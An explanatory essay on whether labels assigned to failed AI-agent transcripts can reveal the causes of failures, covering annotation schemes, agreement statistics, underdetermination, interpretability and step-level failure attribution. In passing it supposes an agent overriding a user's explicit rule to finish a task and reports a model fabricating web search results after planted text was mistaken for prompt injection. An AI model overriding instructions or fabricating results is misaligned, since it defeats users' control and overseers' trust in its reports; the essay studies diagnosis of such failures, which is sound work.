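# Can transcript labels identify the causes of AI model failures?

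## Failure labels and the causal claims in them

A large language model is a program that generates text. An AI agent is a large language model equipped with tools, so it can take a series of steps such as searching the web, running code or booking a flight. When an agent or chatbot fails at a task, developers read the transcript to find out what went wrong. The transcript, also called a trace or trajectory, records the prompts, the replies, the tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model wrote. Developers then sort the failures into categories such as "misread intent", "abandoned context", "hallucination" or "deception". These categories are called failure labels, and assigning them from the transcript alone is called behavioural annotation.

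The practice is useful because developers can't tell from a success rate what to repair, and reading everything by hand takes too long. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of systems in which several agents cooperate, describes errors that spread from one agent to the next until their origin is hard to see.

A failure label such as "misread intent" sounds like a finding about what happened inside the model, but the annotator has seen only text. Whether the text supports that finding is a separate question from whether the label is useful.

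### How a failed run gets its label

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a labelling scheme that several later projects reuse or compare their work with. Six experts read 150 transcripts from five multi-agent systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted every failure in their own words, without preset categories. They compared and grouped their notes until further reading turned up nothing new. This took each expert more than 20 hours.

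Three annotators then turned the groups into a codebook, a set of definitions that different people can apply in the same way. In each of three rounds, they independently labelled a different set of five transcripts, argued over their differences, and rewrote, merged or dropped definitions. The final codebook had 14 failure modes under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The most common were needless repetition of steps (15.7 percent), a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action (13.2 percent), and failure to notice that the task was finished (12.4 percent).

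By the final rounds the annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most transcripts, so two annotators who ticked almost no labels would agree most of the time.

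Cemri and colleagues used an AI judge, OpenAI's o1 model, to label the rest. They gave it a transcript, the definitions and some worked examples, and compared its labels with those of the human experts. The judge reached 94 percent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 with the examples, and 89 percent and 0.58 without them. Both pairs of figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 74 percent, so an accuracy of 89 percent is less impressive than it looks. With the examples, the judge found 77 percent of the failures that the humans had marked. The full collection has 1,642 transcripts from seven systems. A check on two systems that were not used to draft the scheme gave a kappa of 0.79, but Cemri and colleagues describe that figure in one place as agreement between humans and in another as the judge's.

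Other researchers now use the scheme as is. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge assign MAST labels to their own system's failed runs and checked a sample of the labels against human annotations.

### Two definitions, taken apart

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, sorted 170 failed agent runs into nine categories. The category closest to "misread intent" is "Intent–Plan Misalignment", defined as "The agent misinterprets the user's goal or constraints and produces an incorrect plan." Anyone can check whether the plan is incorrect by comparing it with the user's request, but saying that the agent misinterpreted the request is a claim about how the plan came about.

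Barke and colleagues' checklist for applying the label also combines criteria that a reader can check in the transcript with a claim about what the model understood. The transcript can usually show whether the plan serves a different goal or breaks a key constraint. It can also help show whether a tool error was the main cause, since tool errors tend to leave a message. But the checklist also requires deciding whether the misalignment is "due to misunderstanding" rather than to missing information. Showing that the information was there doesn't establish a misunderstanding, because a model might understand the goal correctly and still plan badly. Elsewhere, Barke and colleagues describe the same label as covering an agent that "forms the wrong plan from the correct intent", which is close to the opposite account of what the model did.

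In one of their annotated runs, a team of agents repeatedly searches the web without finding information for a specified date, and the lead agent then tries to make contact by email. At step 66, the annotation labels this "Intent Plan Misalignment" because email might not be a good strategy. When the lead agent tries email again at step 70, the stated reason is that it did not properly interpret the user's intent. The conduct is the same, but the reason has changed from a criticism of the strategy to a claim about its cause. An agent that understood the request perfectly but had run out of web pages might have done the same thing.

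The closest label to "abandoned context" is "Context Miss", which *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines as "Overlooks relevant information from history, causing incomplete reasoning." The paper's diagnostic software, AgentScope, infers that the model overlooked something from either of two signs, without observing it directly. The first is that the agent says some information is missing when it is present earlier in the transcript. This is a good test because both of the contradictory passages are in the transcript. The second is that the agent reaches a definite conclusion without citing evidence from the context, which shows only that the agent did not write down its grounds.

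MAST has a neighbouring label, "loss of conversation history", whose definition mentions unexpected truncation of the context. Truncation happens when the program that runs the agent cuts off earlier text before passing the rest to the model. A log of the model's actual inputs can show whether this happened. If the text was cut, the model could not have overlooked it, but an annotator who sees only the conversation might well write "abandoned context".

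### Four claims in one label

Suppose a user asks for a flight under $400, the agent books one for $520, and an annotator labels the failure "misread intent". The annotator could be making any of four claims, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | In the flight example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The ticket costs $120 more than the user allowed | The request and the booking record |
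| At which step | The search at step 4 left out the price limit, and no later step repaired this | The transcript, plus a judgement about which errors the agent could still have repaired |
| Which change would have prevented it | A reminder of the limit just before the search would have led to a cheaper ticket | A new run with that one change |
| Which internal mechanism produced it | The model treated the limit as a preference and not as a condition | Measurements and experiments inside the model |

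Locating the step is a separate research problem, and success rates so far are modest. Testing the claim about prevention requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one factor to see whether the behaviour changes. A convenient way to intervene is replay, which restores a recorded run up to a chosen step and continues from there, with or without a change.

Cemri and colleagues tested possible causes by changing the prompt and the system. They asked ChatDev, a multi-agent system that imitates a software company, to write a version of Wordle with a new word each day, and it wrote a program with a fixed word list. They name three possible sources of this type of failure: the system's design, a vague user prompt, and the limits of the underlying model. ChatDev still used a fixed word list when the prompt explicitly ruled one out, which suggests that the vague prompt was not the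 only cause. They then improved the role descriptions of ChatDev's agents, keeping the model and user prompts the same, and report a 9.4 percent gain in task success. Adding a step that checked the result against the overall objective gave a 15.6 percent gain.

That is good evidence about which repairs help on average, but weaker evidence about any single labelled run. It provides little evidence about the model's internals, because a final check catches errors regardless of their cause.

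The claim about mechanism concerns the computation inside the model that produced the behaviour, and researchers study it with different tools. Two of these tools use activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the user has set a price limit. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In steering, researchers intervene inside the model by adding a chosen direction to the activations to see how the behaviour changes.

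Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer or action, is part of the transcript, though it can look like a direct view of the model's computation. Qi and colleagues describe it as a technique for getting better results on complex tasks. It can improve results without accurately recording how the model reached them. Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which a stated explanation matches what caused the output.

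### Why agreement does not make a label true

Reliability is how far annotators agree with one another, while validity is whether a label is true of what it is meant to describe. The MAST annotators reached close agreement by revising the definitions until they agreed. This is the proper way to write a codebook, and the kappa of 0.88 shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently. But the kappa would have been just as high if all three annotators had made the same mistaken inference about a cause.

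An average kappa can also be high when agreement on one label is poor. Barke and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, across all nine categories together. Their percentages imply that Intent–Plan Misalignment was the decisive failure in only about 13 of the 170 runs, so the average reveals almost nothing about how well people agree on that category. On a set of customer-service tasks, their AI judge matched the human label in 5.6 percent of its attempts at these cases when given the checklist, and in 61.1 percent when also given a list of the rules the agent had broken. The cases were few (apparently six runs, judged three times each), but the category's definition was the same in both conditions, and the result depended almost entirely on whether the judge saw the list.

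*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to judge whether chatbot conversations contained a failure and whether the failure was visible. The annotators' kappa was 0.62 when they read the transcripts, 0.84 when they saw only a short summary of cues, such as "user expresses frustration", and 0.77 when they saw both. The summaries came from tags by the same two models and a third, so some of the agreement was already in the input. Potts and Sudhof chose the summary method because they wanted to count broad patterns, and consistency is useful for that, but the higher kappa is no reason to think the individual labels are more accurate.

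Agreement also tends to fall as labels become more specific. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Jaccard overlap between annotators' labels (the share of all assigned labels that the annotators have in common) was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for fine ones. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, AI judges given identical inputs and definitions could still disagree about the detailed cause of a failure. Judges can even be wrong about what happened. On one class of attacks against coding agents, Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, found gaps of 73 to 100 percentage points between a judge's verdicts and what the code did.

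Testing whether labels are valid requires cases where the right answer is known, and researchers can create such cases by planting failures. Bi and colleagues took runs in which agents had succeeded, introduced errors of a chosen type that made the task fail, and discarded unconvincing results by hand. This left 303 transcripts spread roughly evenly over ten categories, so random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. A GPT-5.1 judge given the list of categories in its prompt named the planted type in 18 to 19 percent of cases. AgentScope, which breaks the transcript into structured steps and checks for each failure type separately, managed about 45 percent with the same model. These scores are low even though the test is easy in one respect, since a judge only has to name the type of error the researchers inserted. Knowing that type doesn't tell us what computation inside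 a model would produce the same error unprompted.

### What labels do well

Much work with labels doesn't need the claim about mechanism. Potts and Sudhof estimated how many chatbot failures escape the usual warning signs, such as complaints and corrections from users. Opus 4.6 labelled 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and marked 62,557 of them as containing a failure. Of those failures, 79 percent were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, so a company that watched only for unhappy users would miss them. Another 12 percent were visible and 9 percent were mixed.

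The share of failures that are invisible depends on the length of the conversation. In 63 percent of the sample, the user wrote a single message and so had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share drops to 50 percent. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. Failures became much rarer but stayed mostly invisible, which is less surprising given that the format leaves no room for the user to react.

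Their categories make modest claims, which suits the evidence. The counterpart of "misread intent" is "the silent mismatch", in which the AI addresses a different goal from the one the user intended and neither side mentions it. An annotator still has to guess what the user wanted, but not what the model understood. Under the full definitions, which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reprints, the annotator looks for signs in the transcript, such as similar replies over several turns or user corrections that change nothing.

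Failure categories can help predict failures without explaining what causes them. Saban ran 18 models on 2,664 benchmark tasks, kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model failed, and grouped these mainly by which models passed and which failed. He then left one model out, rebuilt the groups from the others, and used the record of the most similar remaining model to predict which groups the omitted model would mostly fail. The predictions reached an AUC of 0.88, which means that, given one group the model mostly fails and one it does not, the method ranks the failing group as riskier 88 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent. A simple majority vote among the other models had an AUC of 0.74.

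Forming these groups did not require reading any transcripts, and most of them mix subjects, such as factual questions and programming exercises. GPT-5.4 named each group afterwards from five examples. The predictions would have been just as accurate if the groups had been numbered instead of named.

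## Why one transcript fits several causes

A developer asks an AI agent to tidy a software project and tells it to leave the folder "archive" alone. Twenty steps later, the agent edits a file in that folder without giving a reason. It may have missed the rule, which was near the top of a long prompt. It may have understood the rule but broken it to get the job done. Or it may have decided the rule did not apply, perhaps because it read "leave alone" as "do not delete". The transcript contains the rule and the edit, which fit all three explanations.

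Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more causes equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. If apples cost $1 and oranges $2, someone who spent $10 on both cannot have bought six oranges, but may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. A transcript likewise rules out some causes (here, that nobody told the agent about the folder) but leaves others possible.

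How serious the problem is depends on how far the rival mechanisms agree.

| Grade | What two different mechanisms share | What can still separate them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One transcript | More runs, with the same prompt or a changed one; a log of what the model actually received |
| 2 | Their behaviour on every prompt anyone has tested | A new prompt on which they would behave differently; evidence from inside the model |
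| 3 | Their behaviour on every possible prompt | Only evidence from inside the model, or about how it came to be built |

Most arguments over failure labels are about a single transcript, where the remedy is cheap.

### Putting numbers on the folder case

Suppose the developer's experience with similar agents suggests a probability of 0.5 that the agent missed the rule, 0.3 that it overrode it, and 0.2 that it thought the rule did not apply. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on these figures:

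P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) / P(evidence)

In Bayes' rule, P(evidence) is the sum of the numerator over all the causes. If each cause makes the transcript equally likely, that likelihood cancels and the probabilities stay at their prior values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Reading the transcript more closely or asking ten annotators does not help. An annotator who writes "missed the rule" has a 0.5 chance of being right, which is the prior probability of that cause.

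The developer now replays the run from just before the edit, with the rule restated in the latest message, and the agent edits the folder again. If the agent had missed the rule, a reminder should usually prevent the edit, so suppose the chance that it repeats the edit is only 0.1 in that case. Suppose the chance is 0.8 if the agent was overriding the rule and 0.5 if it thought the rule did not apply.

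| Cause | Prior | Chance of recurrence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the rule | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Overrode it | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Thought it did not apply | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The products add up to 0.39, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. The most probable cause has changed, but the chance that it is wrong is still more than one in three. If the agent had left the folder alone this time, the probability of "missed the rule" would have risen to 0.74.

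The result depends on the chances of recurrence, which are assumptions. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, argued that a hypothesis makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. In the folder case, the prediction that a reminder will prevent an oversight from recurring assumes that the model received the reminder. If the program running the agent often drops messages, the chance of recurrence after an oversight might be 0.5. The posteriors would then be 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17, and the test would barely help identify the cause.

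W. V. O. Quine, a philosopher who extended Duhem's point to all knowledge, held that anyone can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. Someone who favors the label "missed the rule" can always defend it by saying that the reminder was badly worded. Such defenses are sometimes right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, when Newton's theory mispredicted the orbit of Uranus, astronomers kept the theory, postulated another planet and found Neptune. When they did the same for Mercury, the planet they postulated did not exist. It is therefore sensible to test the defense, in this case by checking the log or rewording the reminder.

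The list of causes is also an assumption. Duhem asked whether two physical hypotheses ever exhaust the possibilities, and the three probabilities above add up to 1 only because the developer considered only three causes. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, fabricated web search results after researchers had planted defamatory claims about the company in the real ones. This looked like deception, but Anthropic's investigation found that the model took the planted text for a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack it through text it reads, and that training had taught it to ignore such text. A judge choosing between "deception" and "hallucination" could not have selected that cause.

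### Running the same prompt again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single failure may be a fluke. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this kind. They kept the model fixed, drew at least 30 samples for most questions, and split the error in two:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance, summed over all questions, divided by the total error. At 0 the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1 all of its error comes from variance.

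If an edit to the folder counts as 1, leaving it alone counts as 0, and p is the share of runs with an edit, then the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average squared error, which is 1 − p. An agent that edits the folder in 3 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that edits it in 27 has 0.1. For a single yes-or-no failure, the measure therefore carries the same information as the failure rate. It becomes more informative over many questions, or over tasks with many outcomes, such as a set of software tests.

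Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This could be because harder questions require longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the samples for each question at their median length and compared the two halves. Errors in the longer half were still more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

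Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. Averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. Agents often can't average several attempts, because their actions change the world and a second attempt would start from a different state.

In one example, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected. An annotator who named a motive after reading one response could not have known that the next would differ.

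High bias does not identify a cause, however. Hägele and colleagues describe bias-dominated failures as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but they measured only outcomes and did not study mechanisms. A model that overlooks a rule every time because of the rule's position in the prompt would also score as highly biased.

Repeating the run is more useful if the developer also changes the prompt. On the chances assumed above, 30 runs with the rule restated should produce about 3 edits if the agent had missed the rule, 24 if it was overriding it and 15 if it thought the rule did not apply. If the developer saw 24, the probability of "overrode it" would rise above 0.99. That calculation assumes the same cause applies to every run. If the agent overlooks the rule in some runs and overrides it in others, there could still be 24 edits, even though no single cause explains them all.

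### When every test so far agrees

Two mechanisms can easily behave alike on a whole set of tests. David Marr (1982), who studied vision, argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. His example was a cash register. The top level describes what it computes and why, which in this case is addition, because addition matches our rules for combining prices. The middle level describes how it represents numbers and which procedure it follows, and the bottom level describes the physical parts. A register that works in decimal and one that works in binary can print the same total for every customer, so someone with only the receipts could work out the top level but not the middle one.

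Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, is a recent illustration of Marr's point. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Centaur predicted people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Later tests by other researchers gave reason to doubt that it reached its choices much as people do. When they reworded tasks in ways that changed their meaning for people, Centaur's predictions no longer matched people's choices. When researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still predicted what properly instructed people had chosen, which suggests that it was not using the instructions' meaning.

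The many earlier tests did not include cases where a person and a pattern-matcher would respond differently. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can fit human data well on average and still fail the few comparisons that an experiment was designed to make. The folder agent also needs tests chosen to distinguish between the possible explanations. Another hundred ordinary clean-up jobs would add little evidence, but a job in which editing the folder saves no effort would add more. An agent that overrides rules to finish the work would have no reason to edit the folder in that job, while an agent that missed the rule might still edit it.

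### When every possible test would agree

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would seem intelligent in any conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into that time. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types its next line. Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

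Nobody could build this machine, since Block himself estimated the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was challenging a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a fair defence in a dispute about concepts, but it is less persuasive for a developer choosing between two plausible faults. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes even the conceptual point, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

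Block also gave an example that anyone could carry out. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play at either board is brilliant, but it is no evidence of skill. Someone who can see both boards will work this out in a few moves. Outside thought experiments, rival explanations usually differ somewhere too, and the investigator has to find out where. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science similarly grant that any theory could have a rival that no evidence could distinguish from it, but they want to see a convincing one before they give the theory up.

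### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for causes inside the model. It is a file of numbers, so they can measure and alter every part of it, which they can't do with a brain. In much of this work, they look for circuits, which are small parts of the network that each carry out a given task.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the usual assumption that a model uses one circuit for each task. They scored each circuit by how much of the full model's performance remained when they disabled everything else. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than having no circuit. (Researchers call this score faithfulness, a term that has a different meaning for chains of thought.) In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition problems scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is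 in which box. A circuit found on the box task scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. The model apparently uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. But when the researchers mixed the two sets of examples, the standard method returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks. A researcher could not tell from those scores that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior even within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another. Of 136 pairs from three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. A one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other, so the 7 pairs with no transfer are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.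 The tasks were simple, and the models had at most eight billion parameters. Still, if examples of a single task can involve different mechanisms, there is little reason to expect one mechanism behind everything that an annotator calls "misread intent". A study that pooled all those cases might still find a single circuit, even if the mechanisms differed.

A harder problem is that even one behaviour of one small network may have many internal explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every candidate explanation of the kinds they were considering. They found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. The neurons in each part could be interpreted as logic gates in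 an average of 535.8 consistent ways.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. A location counted only if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. Both algorithms passed this test, at 159 locations in total. In further experiments, larger networks had more explanations. The median network had 38 explanations of the first type when its hidden layers had two neurons, and about 910,000 when they had five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the count, but the effect levelled off after four tasks.

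Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks. They say that large language models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects this should explain why. Their first test is partly behavioural because it checks only whether a part of the network gives the right outputs, so it is unsurprising that many parts pass. The second involves intervening on the network's internals, which makes its failure to single out one explanation more troubling. However, many of the rival explanations differ only in which neurons perform the computation, and the developer with the edited folder doesn't need to know that. "Missed the rule" and "overrode it" are broader explanations, and internal evidence might distinguish them without identifying a unique circuit.

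In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) show that internal evidence can distinguish between causes of similar behaviour in a favourable case. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks from each. All the networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so an observer could have learned almost nothing from accuracy alone about which algorithm a network ran. They then compared the networks' internal representations using a score that approaches 1 when the representations give no way to tell two groups of networks apart. The score was high for networks running the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting.

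Sun and Toneva knew the right answers because they had written the algorithms. Nobody has a reference model known to miss rules and another known to override them, and simpler tools, such as probes, also make errors. Internal measurements can narrow down the possible causes, but interpreting them requires other assumptions, as Duhem said of every experiment.

### The view that behaviour is enough

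Some philosophers would say that when a label names a motive, searching for a hidden cause is a mistake. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether a person has a belief is an internal fact that observers make educated guesses about, like whether the person has a virus. On the second, it is like whether the person has style or talent. Dennett's own position, the intentional stance, treats a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* stresses that motives, on this view, are objective patterns in the behaviour, and that they predict it unusually well for how simple they are.

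Dennett imagined Martians who can predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes while phoning in an order for 500 General Motors shares. *The intentional stance*, a course page on his work, explains that the Martians have missed a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. A researcher who had traced every activation behind the folder edit could miss a pattern in the same way.

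*If we had a misalignment warning shot* adopts a view of this kind for AI models, defining motivations as simple factors that help explain behaviour across many contexts. On this definition, "It overrode the rule to finish the job" predicts that the edits should become more common when the rule blocks the task, become rarer when the agent has another way to finish, and continue when the developer restates the rule. If they do, the developer has established the motive in the only sense possible on this view. It is then no objection that several different circuits could produce the edits, since any of them could realise the same motive.

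This is a good reason to take behavioural tests seriously, and for many decisions a developer only needs a factor that predicts what the agent will do next. But a motive in this sense is a summary of the agent's behaviour across situations, so labelling it doesn't identify the internal mechanism. Some questions also depend on what the agent registered at the time, such as whether the edit was misalignment or a mistake. The essay distinguishes the two by asking whether the system knew it was going against the user's intent.

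There may also be no simple factor to find. According to the same essay, a model could be "split-brained", holding a belief at one point in the text and not at another, or one circuit could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The scatter that Hägele and colleagues measured suggests that simple motives will predict behavior least well on long tasks, where people most want an explanation. Even when a motive does predict behavior well, showing this takes runs in several different situations, so the intentional stance doesn't support naming a motive after reading one transcript.

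## Finding the step that made an agent fail

Asking where a run went wrong is more modest than asking why. In failure attribution, a judge reads the transcript of a failed run and names the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task through an imagined correction. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. If the run would then succeed, step t contains a "decisive error". A run can have several of these, so the answer is the earliest:

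t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τₜ is the run with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, on this definition. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems answering questions that required searching the web and reading files. Automatically assembled teams of agents produced 126 of the runs, each at most ten steps long. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and some exceed 100 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion. The definition depends on what happens when a step is corrected, but the experts only read transcripts, so each label is a prediction of what a correction would have done.

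The first results, from 2025, were poor. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, identified the responsible agent most often when it saw the whole transcript (53.5 percent of the time). It identified the step most often when it saw one step at a time and stopped at the first error (14.2 percent). On the short runs, when it saw the whole transcript, it identified the step less often than random guessing, which is right 19 percent of the time.

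### How well judges do now

Judges have improved considerably. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported new results on Who&When. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short runs, at 52.4 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long runs, at 39.3 percent. The comparison did not include later models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

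These figures come from few transcripts. Zheng and colleagues do not state the size of their test sets, but their percentages fit 63 short runs and 28 long ones. The best scores would then be 33 correct answers on the short runs and 11 on the long ones, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 40 to 64 percent and about 24 to 58 percent. These intervals would be too wide to rank the leading models.

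Still, the best judges clearly use the content of the transcripts. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) calculated how well a judge could score without reading the transcripts. Always naming the first step is right for 16 percent of the short runs, and always naming the last step is right for 12 percent of the long ones.

Part of the difficulty in very long runs is finding the evidence. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They found that judges tend to settle early on a plausible cause. When they told Opus 4.8 over three further turns to challenge its answer and read new evidence, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned causes, rose from 0.471 to 0.608.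 Telling it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. GPT-5.5 gained equally from both instructions. On the short Who&When runs, the instruction to keep searching lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437. A judge reads nearly everything in these runs the first time, so the instruction probably just put pressure on it to change its answer.

### Information inside the judge

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether weak judges contain information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. They ran seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, over the transcripts and recorded the models' activations at the end of each step. They then trained linear probes to distinguish the labelled step from the others, and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

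The probes beat the best of three prompting methods for every model, on both short and long runs. For Qwen 7B, the largest model, step accuracy rose from 14.3 to 47.6 percent on the short runs. On the long runs it rose from 7.1 to 28.6 percent, apparently from 2 to 8 of 28 transcripts.

Zheng and colleagues then intervened on the models. They looked for attention heads that concentrated on the labelled step. (Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text.) They used a vote among these heads to choose a step, then pushed the model's answer towards it. Step accuracy was higher than with the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and data. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the information can improve the answer.

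However, the probes read the activations of the judge, not those of the agent that failed. In the short runs, the agents used GPT-4o, while the judges were Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that processed the transcripts afterwards. Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only that the judge's activations distinguish the faulty step, not what the agent had represented when it made the mistake.

The comparison also favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not. A trained classifier can pick up regularities in the labels without checking for errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark that mixes errors inserted by researchers with errors that agents made on their own. A probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B found 77.8 percent of the inserted errors but only 30.9 percent of the natural ones. A classifier given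 only the words of one step at a time found 65.7 and 20.0 percent, respectively. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, found 48.1 and 54.5 percent.

The errors in Who&When occurred naturally, so signs that an error was inserted can't explain Zheng and colleagues' result. The position of a step or the name of the agent speaking could still explain part of it. Zheng and colleagues trained two probes per layer and do not explain how they chose the one they reported. Choosing the probe that did best on the test transcripts would inflate the score.

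### Failures without a single faulty step

Comparing a judge's answer with a label is informative only if the label is right, and some runs may have no right label. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and found the label doubtful in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. In five, the fault was hard to assign to one agent. For example, a lead agent told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the doubtful ones.

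Naagarajan and Streif found many failures in which no step made success impossible. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which success depends on the final state of a database. After each change an agent made, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. In 530 of 596 failures, the right state remained reachable throughout, and the agent had stopped early or handed the task to a human. This criterion is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' definition, which counts a step if correcting it would have rescued the run, even if success was still possible after it.

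Naagarajan and Streif labelled such failures by convention, marking the point where the agent gave up. That is usually the last step, so a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on three sets of runs. When they counted only failures with a verified decisive step, the rule did about as well as chance.

Planted errors avoid this problem but can leave clues to their location. In one set of runs that Xu and Gao examined, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error. Judges trained on labels from these runs were at least 99.7 percent accurate. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the same judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

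### Editing the step and continuing the run

Researchers can also test an attribution instead of comparing it with a label. Ma and colleagues' software, DoVer, divides a failed run into attempts, each starting where the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes which step went wrong and rewrites the lead agent's plan or its instruction to another agent. DoVer then restores the run to that step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times per edit to reduce the influence of chance.

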